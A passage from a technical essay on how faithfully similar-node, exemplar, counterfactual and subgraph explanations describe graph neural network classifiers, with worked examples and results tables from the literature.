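The list can therefore conflict with the prediction. Suppose embeddings have two entries. The output layer uses the first entry as the score for class X and its negative as the score for class Y, and it ignores the second entry. A target at (0.3, 0) gets class X. Labelled node $a$, at (−0.1, 0.2), belongs to class Y, and labelled node $b$, at (0.5, 0.9), belongs to class X. The distance also counts the second entry, so the target is closer to $a$ (0.45) than to $b$ (0.92), and the list starts with a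 node from class Y even though the prediction is class X.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, multiply each entry by its weight for the predicted class before measuring distances. In the example, this changes the distances to 0.4 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, so $b$ comes first. They report that the retrieved examples then match the network's predictions better. The network still doesn't use these examples, but the list and the output layer rely on the same entries.

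In Kipf and Welling's two-layer graph network, the output layer is a graph convolution, so it combines the target's hidden vector with those of adjacent nodes. A list of similar nodes based only on the target's hidden vector leaves out the adjacent nodes' vectors. Averaging the vectors as the output layer does before comparing nodes would fix this.

A list of similar nodes that agrees with the prediction may repeat the network's mistake. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) describes a theory paper in the Cora dataset that a graph convolutional network misclassified as a neural networks paper. Its embedding lay close to those of the neural networks papers, and the network had made the same mistake on three of the four papers adjacent to it. The nearest labelled papers would probably support the wrong topic too.

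### Measuring the disagreement

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues propose the identical class test. An explanation passes if the most similar training example belongs to the class the model predicted. With $C$ equally common classes, a random choice would pass one time in $C$, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out. Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on images, text and tables, using logistic regression and deep networks. The table gives average pass rates in percent.

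| Similarity measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6 | 75.3 |

With last-layer embeddings, the nearest example's label differed from the prediction about one time in nine. The rate for graph networks could be very different, and published accuracies limit it only loosely. Dai and Wang's results on Cora imply that GCN and GCN-K make different predictions for between 2% and 40% of papers.

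The third measure compares how each example would change the model's weights if training continued on it. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but its near-perfect score on the first test is partly built in. For a linear classifier, they show that the measure equals

$$\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{r}')\,\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the features of the two examples, and $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$ are their predicted probabilities minus their labels. The test example has no label, so the predicted class takes its place. With two classes, the first factor is always 1 if the classes match and −1 if they don't. If the features are also non-negative, no example from the other class can rank above one from the predicted class. Such a list can hardly ever contradict the network, so it also can't warn the reader when the target's closest examples belong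 to another class.

The identical subclass test is harder to pass by using labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged classes, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the target. The test would suit citation networks. For example, one could merge Cora's seven topics into two groups, train a model on the groups, and check whether the nearest labelled paper shares the target's original topic.

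The third test checks whether the list depends on the model's learned weights. It ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly weighted one, and is passed if the two rankings have little correlation. Last-layer embeddings passed. The test may be harder to pass with graph networks, because message passing groups similar papers even with random weights, as the vote on untrained embeddings of ogbn-arxiv showed.

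### Choosing exemplars for a whole class

Someone auditing a network may want to see what it treats as typical of a class, rather than a new list of similar nodes for every target. *GCExplainer* (2021) groups the embeddings into clusters and draws nodes from each cluster with their local graphs. According to *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), GCExplainer shows the five nodes closest to each cluster's centre. The user chooses how many steps each drawing extends from its node, but if the network has three layers, for example, nodes more than three steps away cannot have affected the embedding.

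GnnXemplar selects representative nodes, which it calls exemplars, by coverage. For each training node $u$, it finds the $k$ nearest training nodes with the same predicted class, $N_k(u)$. It then reverses the relation. The reverse $k$-nearest-neighbour set of a node $v$ contains every node that has $v$ among its nearest:

$$R_k(v) = \{\,u : v \in N_k(u)\,\}$$

A node with a large reverse set lies in a dense part of the embedding space and resembles many others. The aim is to choose $b$ exemplars whose reverse sets together cover as many training nodes as possible.

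Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the node that covers the most uncovered nodes. The algorithm tends to avoid redundant exemplars, because a near-copy of one already chosen covers few new nodes. However, it can miss the best set. Suppose $p$ covers nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4, $q$ covers 1, 2 and 5, and $r$ covers 3, 4 and 6. With $b = 2$, the algorithm picks $p$ and then $q$ or $r$, covering five nodes, while $q$ and $r$ together cover all six.

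The greedy set always covers at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set covers. To see why, suppose the best set covers $M$ nodes and the greedy set covers $C$ so far. The best set covers at least $M - C$ nodes that the greedy set has missed, so at least one of its $b$ members covers $(M - C)/b$ of them or more. The greedy algorithm picks a node at least as good, which closes at least $1/b$ of the gap. After $b$ steps, the remaining gap is at most

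$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)^{b} M \;\leq\; \frac{M}{e}$$

In the experiments, $k$ is 5 and the selection stops at 95% coverage instead of at a fixed $b$. By the same argument, if $b$ exemplars could cover every training node, the greedy algorithm needs at most $3b$ to reach 95%. That may still be a lot of exemplars on a large graph, because reverse sets contain only $k = 5$ nodes on average.

Comparing all pairs of training nodes is slow, so the method can find the nearest nodes for only a random sample. The sample size needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the graph. On WikiCS, full selection took 690 seconds, and samples of 5–10% gave nearly the same results much faster.

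### Rules written by a language model

GnnXemplar uses a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to turn exemplars into rules. The language model receives an exemplar, up to 50 nodes from its reverse set and 50 from outside it, and writes a short Python function that should return true for nodes in the set and false for the others. The system runs the function, reports the nodes it got wrong, and asks for a revision, until accuracy reaches 95% or five rounds have passed. The language model then translates the function into English. A node satisfies the rule for a class if the function for any of that class's exemplars returns true for it.

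One function for Cora's "rule learning" topic gives a paper 0.5 points for terms such as "hypothesis space", 0.3 if over 80% of adjacent papers are on rule learning, and 0.2 if over 80% of papers two steps away are on rule learning. A paper needs 0.5 points, which it can get from its terms alone or by meeting both neighbour conditions.

In this rule, the topics of the surrounding papers are the network's own predictions, so the rule partly explains one prediction by others. Where linked papers usually share a topic, this can work very well without showing how the network recognises the topic.

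To test the rules, *GnnXemplar* measures fidelity, the share of test nodes on which a rule's output matches the network's prediction. The last column gives the best result from three methods designed for classifying whole graphs. A dash means none of them produced a usable one.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Best other fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
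| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | – |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | – |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Questions | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | – |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

These scores seem to come from equal numbers of nodes inside and outside each class. One of the competing methods has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on Citeseer, which is what a rule accepting every node would get on such a sample. A fidelity of 0.50 is therefore no better than accepting every node, and the competitors barely exceed it. GnnXemplar clearly exceeds it, but its rules still miss 42% of the nodes that the network puts in a class on WikiCS. Precision would also be lower in practice. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes, nodes outside a class outnumber those inside by 39 to 1 on average,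 and at that ratio the same rules would have a precision of only about 70%.

Replacing the exemplars with random nodes lowered fidelity, and so did asking for each rule in one attempt without feedback. Fidelity also varied with $k$ on WikiCS, from 0.72 at $k = 1$ to 0.78 at $k = 5$ and 0.69 at $k = 100$.

The rules exposed a fault in the network trained on Questions, a graph of users on a question-and-answer site. Inactive users there mostly link to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class required at least half of a user's adjacent nodes to be inactive. The rule seemed implausible at first, but it described the network faithfully. When the researchers plotted the predictions, they found that the network was also classifying the active users around inactive ones as inactive.

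### The study with 60 participants

The researchers also asked 60 people, all with a background in computer science or engineering, whether they preferred explanations of a class as text or as one or more subgraphs. Each person answered five questions about three datasets, and saw the same explanation in both formats for each question.

The 60 participants chose text over subgraphs in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of them chose text more often than subgraphs. Text received between 36 and 43 of the 60 votes on each question. The question with the closest vote used a deliberately small and simple subgraph, to check that people weren't choosing text automatically. On that question, the preference for text was not statistically significant.

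A drawing can't show hundreds of node features, so the researchers left them out of the text too. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that participants didn't judge the keyword rules that the method normally produces. Participants also reported only which format they preferred. Asking them to predict the network's output for new nodes would have shown which format helped them understand the network. The study compared rules with subgraphs, so it doesn't show whether people would rather have a rule or a list of similar nodes.

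### From exemplars to features

GnnXemplar uses only the embeddings, so it doesn't show how features and links interact inside the network, a limitation noted in its paper. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) addresses the features by picking ten exemplars per class that lie far apart in the embedding space, then using gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the network's score for the class.

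They tested it by planting a false clue, a feature present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, and retraining the network. The clue ranked among the top three features in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. But a simple count of common features would probably rank it first too, since few words appear in 95% of the papers on a topic. A stricter test would also plant a clue that the network can't use, and check that the method ignores it.

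Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, derive rules without exemplars. For each node, they find a minimal set of features, on the node itself or on others, that guarantees the predicted class, and then train decision trees on these sets. The rules are therefore based on features that guarantee the network's prediction rather than on similarity between its embeddings. The method applies only to simple graph convolution networks.

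### Similar nodes with different predictions

An explanation can also use a very similar node that the network classifies differently, instead of nodes that share the target's class. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such a node counterfactual evidence in *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*. In their example from a German credit dataset, the network approves one customer and rejects another with similar features and links.

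Both nodes come from the test set, and the network predicts their classes. Neither needs a known label, so the pair is evidence of how the network behaves, not of which class is correct.

The similarity score adapts the Weisfeiler–Lehman method for comparing graphs. The original method gives each node a label and repeatedly replaces it with a code for that label and the labels of adjacent nodes. After $L$ rounds, the code summarises everything within $L$ steps. Qiu and colleagues replace the codes with feature vectors:

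$$\mathbf{x}_v^{(l+1)} = \alpha\,\mathbf{x}_v^{(l)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \cos\!\big(\mathbf{x}_v^{(l)}, \mathbf{x}_u^{(l)}\big)\,\mathbf{x}_u^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_v^{(0)}$ contains the node's original features, $N(v)$ is the set of nodes adjacent to $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the node's own vector. A node's summary vector is the sum of its vectors from all rounds, including the original features. The similarity of two nodes is the cosine of the angle between their summary vectors. This calculation needs no training, so the same scores can be used for any graph network.

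Because of this independence, the score can leave out differences that the network uses. Suppose papers $p$ and $q$ both have features (1, 0), but $p$ links only to a paper with features (0, 1) and $q$ only to one with features (1, 0). The cosine between $p$ and its adjacent paper is zero, so that paper drops out of the sum. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and one round, the summary vectors are (1.5, 0) for $p$ and (2, 0) for $q$. These point the same way, so the two papers have a similarity of 1. But if neither adjacent paper has other links, a graph convolution averages the features to (0.5, 0.5) for $p$ and (1, 0) for $q$, and could easily separate them. So when the network classifies two nodes differently, a high score between them doesn't prove that it treated equivalent nodes inconsistently.

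### Searching for the pairs

For a single target node, the basic search compares the target with every test node that has a different predicted class and keeps the most similar one. To find the best pairs in the whole test set, it repeats this for every test node. If all the predictions and summary vectors are computed in advance, the search only has to make the comparisons.

A faster version divides the nodes into clusters and searches only the target's cluster. This can miss the best match if the target is near the boundary of its cluster. Qiu and colleagues therefore cluster the nodes repeatedly, each time giving more weight to nodes that were previously near a boundary. They then search the target's cluster in the clustering that places the target closest to a centre. With 50 clusterings of ten clusters each, this method found nodes almost as similar to the targets as those found by the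 full search. Building the index took 159 seconds for Pubmed and about 25 minutes for a graph of 1.57 million Amazon products.

### Errors and unequal treatment

On Cora and Pubmed, a graph convolutional network was much less accurate on the most similar pairs of differently classified nodes than on the whole test set. Accuracy approached the overall level as Qiu and colleagues included less similar pairs. They conclude that the most similar pairs lie close to the boundary between classes, where errors concentrate.

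Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If two nodes have the same true class and the network predicts different classes for them, at most one prediction can be right, so accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 50%. The finding is still useful because a person with limited time can use it to choose which predictions to check.

Fine-tuning the network on the top 1,200 results for Pubmed made it more accurate on the remaining test nodes. However, Qiu and colleagues compare the fine-tuned network only with the original one. Labels for 1,200 randomly chosen papers might have helped too.

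They also looked for unfairness in a network that predicts bail outcomes for 18,876 defendants. To compute a feature's discrimination score, they take each defendant who has the feature, find the ten most similar defendants who were classified differently, and measure the share who lack it. Being white scored 0.55 under an ordinary graph convolutional network, the highest of any feature. Under FairGNN, a network that Dai and Wang designed to reduce such bias, it scored 0.48 and ranked sixth. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that FairGNN depends less on race.

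The evidence is rather weak. The score fell by only 0.07, and race dropped in the ranking largely because other features rose, with two features about time reaching 0.79. The score also depends on how common a feature is. If half of the defendants were white, about half of a white defendant's ten counterparts would be non-white even if race played no part, giving a score of about 0.5. A fairer measure would subtract the share who differ in that feature among equally similar defendants who got the same prediction.

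### What each kind of example tells a reader

Same-class examples show what a node has in common with known cases, but not how close the network came to predicting a different class. Suppose two papers are both classified under reinforcement learning, and each has five labelled papers on that topic at a similarity of 0.9. The most similar node with a different predicted topic is at 0.89 for the first paper and 0.3 for the second. Their same-class examples look equally convincing, but the first prediction may well be borderline.

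The kinds of example also differ in what a person can do with them. A rejected loan applicant learns little from a similar applicant who was also rejected, except that the lender has been consistent. If the similar applicant was approved, the rejected one has grounds to complain, or at least to ask what made the difference.

We usually can't answer that question from the pair alone, because two real people differ in many ways at once. Keane and colleagues address this problem for time series with a method that starts from the nearest example of another class and uses it to change only the part of the input that matters most to the network. A small change that flips the prediction is much easier to interpret than a whole second case.

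However, altered examples may be impossible in reality, which is why Qiu and colleagues prefer real ones. They give the example of a protein pathway, a chain of interactions that works only when complete. Deleting some interactions might change the network's prediction, but the result would not be a working pathway that a biologist could study. A sensible compromise would be to show the real pair first, then test its differences one at a time and mark any altered version as artificial.

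Keane and colleagues describe a third kind of example, the semi-factual, which shows a change that would not alter the prediction. A farmer might learn that the predicted grass yield would stay at 23 tons even with twice the fertiliser. In a citation network, a semi-factual could be a paper with quite different citations that is still predicted to have the same topic, which would suggest that the wording matters more to the prediction than the citations do.

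People may also judge errors more leniently when they see same-class examples. In image-based user studies summarised by Keane and colleagues, showing the nearest example improved people's view of individual misclassifications, but not their view of a model that made errors. Someone looking for mistakes is therefore better off starting with the differently classified examples.

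## What similar nodes reveal about the model's reasoning

Someone who asks why SE-GNN classified a paper under reinforcement learning may want to know how the model got from its similarity scores to that topic, why the scores came out as they did, or which training data made the model behave this way. Dai and Wang write that the nearest labelled nodes and their scores "can clearly explain the predictive label". This is true of the step from scores to topic, but the list shows much less about where the scores come from, and least about the training data.

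### From the scores to the prediction

The $K$ retrieved nodes, with their labels and vote weights, account for the output exactly. Anyone can add up the weights and get the same probabilities as the model, because nothing else enters the final step. (Checking that these nodes are the $K$ nearest also takes the scores of the labelled nodes that missed the cut.)

A shortened list guarantees the prediction only if the predicted class's lead among the listed nodes exceeds the total weight of the omitted ones. With $K = 25$ and nearly equal weights, thirteen papers on one topic are enough. A program could add papers to the list until the rest can no longer change the result, so borderline predictions would get longer lists.

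We can measure how much a prediction depends on one labelled node by removing that node from the retrieval set and repeating the vote with the encoder unchanged. The table shows the results for the constructed example, with $K = 3$ and $\tau = 1$.

| Node removed | Nodes that vote | Share of class X | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.689 | X |
| $a$ (class X) | $b$, $c$, $d$ | 0.386 | Y |
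| $b$ (class X) | $a$, $c$, $d$ | 0.410 | Y |
| $c$ (class Y) | $a$, $b$, $d$ | 0.768 | X |
| $d$ (class Y) | $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.689 | X |

The prediction requires both $a$ and $b$, but no edge deletion changed it. With 25 voters instead of three, a single node would matter far less.

### The case for reasoning from examples

In case-based reasoning, a person or program decides a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. The argument for its faithfulness is that the model carries out the steps it displays. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduces ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes and uses the results to classify it. The paper argues against choosing prototypes afterwards because they then take no part in the computation, so explanations based on them aren't always faithful.

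SE-GNN predicts a label by a vote among the similar nodes it lists as its explanation, and the edge matches supply half of each node's score. If a reader finds that a retrieved paper has the wrong topic label, correcting it changes the vote immediately, without retraining, although the encoder was still trained on the wrong label.

People also reason from precedent. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that users had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by contributing features. This is evidence that users find such explanations plausible, but not that the explanations faithfully describe the model's reasoning.

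### Why the scores are what they are

The argument from case-based reasoning stops at the scores, which come from the trained encoder. We can break a score down part of the way. Structure similarity is an average over matched pairs of edges, so a reader can see how much each pair adds. Node similarity, if it is a cosine, is a sum of 64 products, one for each entry of the embeddings:

$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{h}_l) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \frac{h_{tk}\,h_{lk}}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_t \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_l \rVert}$$

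Printing all 64 terms wouldn't help much. On Cora, each entry is a learned nonlinear combination of 1,433 word features from the paper and those adjacent to it, so it doesn't stand for a word or a citation.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that a user who can't see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. I worry at least as much about users who supply their own reason. Similar nodes usually share several traits, and the list of similar nodes doesn't show which traits mattered.

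Suppose a lender has 50 labelled customers. Half have high incomes, live in the north and repaid their loans. The other half have low incomes, live in the south and defaulted. One encoder responds only to income and another only to postcode. For a new applicant with a high income in the north, both encoders retrieve the same 25 customers at $K = 25$, with the same scores, and both predict repayment. A reader who sees 25 northerners with high incomes will probably attribute both predictions to income. The two models' predictions differ only for applicants such as a southerner with a high income, for whom the income encoder retrieves the customers who repaid and the postcode encoder retrieves those who defaulted.

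Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove a similar result for subgraph explanations. They require only that two different classifiers have different explanations for at least one graph that both put in the same class. In their counterexample, one classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge, and the other accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. For both, the smallest subgraph that preserves a positive prediction is any single edge, and the smallest that preserves a negative one is any single node. Their explanations are therefore identical whenever their predictions agree.

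The lender's two models fail the same requirement because they retrieve the same customers whenever they predict the same outcome. Collecting more lists of customers for predictions on which the models agree wouldn't help. A similar applicant with a different predicted outcome, the counterfactual evidence of Qiu and colleagues, would narrow down the possible explanations, and changing one trait at a time would identify the right one.

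### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Even a reader who looks for the right trait may not notice it. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species and tried to make its similarity scores disagree with human judgment. In one example, the network matched a bird's head to a prototype of the same species' head. After Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see, the network matched that prototype to the bird's stomach instead, with an even higher similarity score, and still classified the species correctly.

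Noise of this kind takes deliberate effort, but the problem in Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment could arise by accident. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. Compressed test photographs of those species closely matched their prototypes. When they replaced these with the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person, the similarity dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to use the compression artefacts, but the pictures of matching bird parts did not show this.

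A citation network could have the same fault. If one publisher's abstracts all end with a stock phrase and most of its papers are on one topic, SE-GNN might retrieve papers because they share the phrase. A reader wouldn't notice, because the papers would be on the right topic and from a respectable journal. Hoffmann and colleagues consider such failures more serious in fields like medical imaging, where people are worse at spotting them than with birds. Citation graphs seem closer to medical images in this respect.

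Neither experiment showed that ProtoPNet's explanation misstated its computation, since the model did score the stomach as similar to the prototype. The error was in inferring the model's reason from the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution, and they found that adversarial training and data augmentation made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. SE-GNN already trains on altered graphs, which should help against random noise, but a stock phrase is harder to remove this way. If the phrase has five words and training hides each word independently 20% of the time, all five are hidden in only about one altered copy in 3,000.

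The similarity measure can also be at fault. Hanawa and colleagues ran a test comparing a trained model with a randomly weighted one. Cosine similarity passed on last-layer embeddings but failed on the joined embeddings of all layers, while the dot product failed even on the last layer. The dot product's top example belonged to the predicted class only 57.9% of the time, against 88.8% for the cosine. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so one training example with a very long embedding can rank first for many unrelated targets. ILP-GNN, the link prediction model, ranks adjacent nodes partly by a dot product and may have this problem. SE-GNN's node similarity is close to the measure that passed, provided it uses the cosine, but the tests include nothing comparable to its edge matching.

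### Influential training data

Labelled nodes outside the list have no vote, but they helped train the encoder that produced the list. Each is a target in the classification loss and can be a positive or negative example for other nodes. Unlabelled nodes contribute to training through the contrastive losses. In the constructed example, removing $d$ from the retrieval set changes nothing, but $d$ may have helped push class Y away from $a$ and $b$ during training.

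Koh and Liang (2017) proposed influence functions for tracing a prediction back to its training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model. As Hanawa and colleagues write it, the score for a test example $z$ and a training example $z'$ is

$$R(z, z') = \mathbf{g}_z^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\mathbf{g}_{z'}$$

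where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's weights. Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.

The training examples that most influence a prediction can be very different from those most similar to the target. If the model already fits a training example perfectly, that example's gradient is close to zero, so its influence is too, even if it is an exact copy of the target. A mislabelled or unusual example has a large gradient and can influence many predictions for targets it doesn't resemble. In Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, the example with the highest influence score belonged to the predicted class only 37.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a variant that removes the effect of gradient size. The test measures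 whether an example would look convincing to a user, not whether the influence estimate is correct. A list of influential examples would therefore often make a baffling explanation, but a list of similar ones may leave out the examples that did most to shape the model.

In SE-GNN, a labelled node can affect a prediction both by voting and by training the encoder. Let $f(\theta, S)$ be the predicted class's share of the vote with encoder weights $\theta$ and retrieval set $S$. If retraining without the label of node $v$ gives the weights $\theta_{-v}$, the total effect of that label splits into two parts:

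$$f(\theta_{-v}, S_{-v}) - f(\theta, S) = \underbrace{f(\theta, S_{-v}) - f(\theta, S)}_{\text{through the vote}} + \underbrace{f(\theta_{-v}, S_{-v}) - f(\theta, S_{-v})}_{\text{through training}}$$

The effect through the vote is quick to compute, as in the table above, and is zero for every node outside the list. The effect through training has to be estimated or measured by retraining. A standard influence function accounts only for changes in the weights, so for SE-GNN it would miss the effect through the vote.

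In a graph, hiding a paper's label leaves its words and citations in place, and these still affect the embeddings of adjacent papers. Deleting the paper also removes them, which changes the losses of other training papers. The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that each example adds a separate term to the training loss, which is true of labels but not of whole nodes. Anyone who attributes a prediction to a training node should therefore say whether they removed the label or the node.

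### What happens when the explanation becomes a subgraph

Most tests of faithfulness in self-explainable graph models concern explanations by subgraph. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested models that classify whole graphs. GISST learns which edges and features to keep. ProtGNN compares the graph with prototypes, and PIGNN does the same with individual node embeddings, in two versions called PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T. To measure unfaithfulness, they gave each model its own explanation as the input and compared the outputs:

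$$\mathrm{Unf} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_E)\big)$$

Here $p_G$ contains the class probabilities for the full graph and $p_E$ those for the explanation alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. If the model is certain about the full graph, the formula reduces to the drop in the predicted class's probability, so a score of 0.07 means a fall from 100% to 93%.

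The table compares some of their results with the scores of random subgraphs of the same size. BBBP is a set of molecules classified by whether they enter the brain from the blood. Each graph in Ba2Motif is classified by whether it contains a house-shaped subgraph or a ring of five nodes.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness of explanation | Unfaithfulness of random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
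| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| BBBP | GISST | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

PIGNN+P gave the most faithful explanations on BBBP, but on Ba2Motif its explanations did worse than random subgraphs, even though it classified every graph correctly. A model would score 0.50 if it was certain about the full graph but undecided between two classes when it saw only the explanation. Removing the explanation changed whether PIGNN+P was right in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for random subgraphs, so the model evidently relied on something outside the explanation.

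Random subgraphs also score 0.00 on MUTAG, the same as ProtGNN, so ProtGNN's perfect score does not show that its explanations are faithful. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) had found a similar problem with post-hoc methods in *Probing GNN Explainers*, where randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as the best explainers and sometimes more so. Their measure takes the gap between the model's output on the full input and on the explanation, and averages it over the target node and slightly altered copies of it. Because the measure applies to single nodes, researchers could use it on SE-GNN's explanation subgraphs.

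Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these models may be faithful at the level of prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate prototypes into subgraphs. The final layer uses the similarities to the prototypes, so an explanation based on those similarities is faithful by construction. To show the user something readable, the model has to express a prototype's activation as nodes and edges. Several subgraphs can activate the same prototype, and a subgraph cut out of its surroundings may no longer activate it. The researchers offer this as one possible reason but did not test it.

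Christiansen and colleagues didn't test SE-GNN or node classification, so their numbers don't apply here, but their suggestion does. SE-GNN's equivalent of the prototype activations is the list of retrieved nodes, which represents the vote exactly. The explanation subgraph is a translation that the model produces by averaging the matches and applying a threshold, and neither step affects the prediction. In the earlier edge-deletion calculation, ranking the edges by importance reversed the order of their effects, which is a small example of the loss that Christiansen and colleagues describe. I would therefore trust SE-GNN's full list more than its subgraph.

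### How much faithfulness to ask for

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call a subgraph explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A perfectly faithful explanation meets both conditions. They prove that, for an ordinary graph network that gives different outputs to different inputs, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's class is the entire local graph within the network's reach. This explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned.

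SE-GNN falls outside the theorem because its predictions also depend on labelled nodes elsewhere in the graph, but it faces a similar difficulty. Structure similarity averages over every edge in the target's local graph, so changing almost any edge shifts the scores slightly. A strictly faithful explanation would have to include nearly all of those edges, plus the edges they match around the labelled nodes. Any explanation short enough to read therefore omits something that affected the output, and the important question is how large that effect was.

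Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another, depending on which changes each metric makes to the graph. Some metrics also fail to penalise irrelevant links. A common test of necessity deletes the whole explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. In a chain of nodes, a one-layer network can use only the link between the target and the next node. Deleting that link has the same effect as deleting the whole chain, so an explanation padded with irrelevant links gets the same score as one containing only that link. A low threshold on SE-GNN's edge importance would produce such padding, and this test wouldn't detect it.

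### Explanations that only encode the answer

Models that first extract a subgraph and then classify it can fail in a worse way. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The classifier can then always predict the right class from the node's colour, and the user gets a green or violet node as the explanation.

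Azzolin and colleagues prove that several well-known models can reach the best possible loss in this way, and the same thing also happens in ordinary training. On the coloured graphs, a model called SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes. On images of handwritten digits turned into graphs, it highlighted background pixels and was still 86.8% accurate. Another model, GSAT, correctly picked out the digits, so the problem isn't universal. The experiments involve classifying whole graphs, but Azzolin and colleagues argue that the findings extend to nodes.

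SE-GNN avoids the crudest version, because a retrieved node always votes for its own label and the encoder can't give it another meaning. But the underlying trick still works, since all the labelled nodes are available for every target, just as the green and violet nodes occur in every graph. An encoder could determine the class from any features, including a protected one such as race, and place the target next to the labelled nodes of that class. The retrieved nodes would then show little more than the predicted class. The same encoder also embeds the labelled nodes, so this amounts to the collapse within classes that the contrastive losses make less likely but don't rule out.

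To detect such codes, Azzolin and colleagues keep the explanation fixed, add back different parts of the original graph, and reject the explanation if the prediction ever changes. With up to 50 tries per graph, their test rejected between 48% and 100% of explanations they had trained to be misleading. On some datasets, older metrics rejected almost none. The test can wrongly reject a good explanation if the partial graphs look unlike anything in training. It also can't detect superfluous parts, so one model passed every time on a dataset of sentences because its explanation was the whole graph.

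A related check is to feed the explanation back into the model and compute a new one. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study why the second explanation often differs from the first. Suppressing some edges changes the messages that reach the remaining nodes, and therefore the embeddings from which the model computes edge scores. On graphs with planted patterns, the scores of the planted edges mostly stayed stable, while those of some irrelevant edges shifted. Making the model's explanations much shorter eventually destabilised the important edges' scores too, and accuracy dropped from about 95% to 81%.

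Tai and colleagues use this to correct the first explanation. If an edge first scores $m$ and its score changes by $\Delta$ in the second round, its corrected score is $m(1 - \eta\Delta)$, with a minimum of zero. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.80 to 0.30 gets a corrected score of 0.40, and one that falls from 0.70 to 0.65 gets about 0.67, so the steadier edge now ranks higher. SE-GNN's edge importance could shift for the same reason, and also because the altered target might retrieve different labelled nodes. But stability wouldn't prove that an edge mattered to the prediction, since an edge that matches equally well around every labelled node would also be stable.

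### Checks for an explanation by similar nodes

Four checks more directly address what a list of similar nodes leaves unexplained. None requires known correct answers, and three take little enough computation to run on many predictions.

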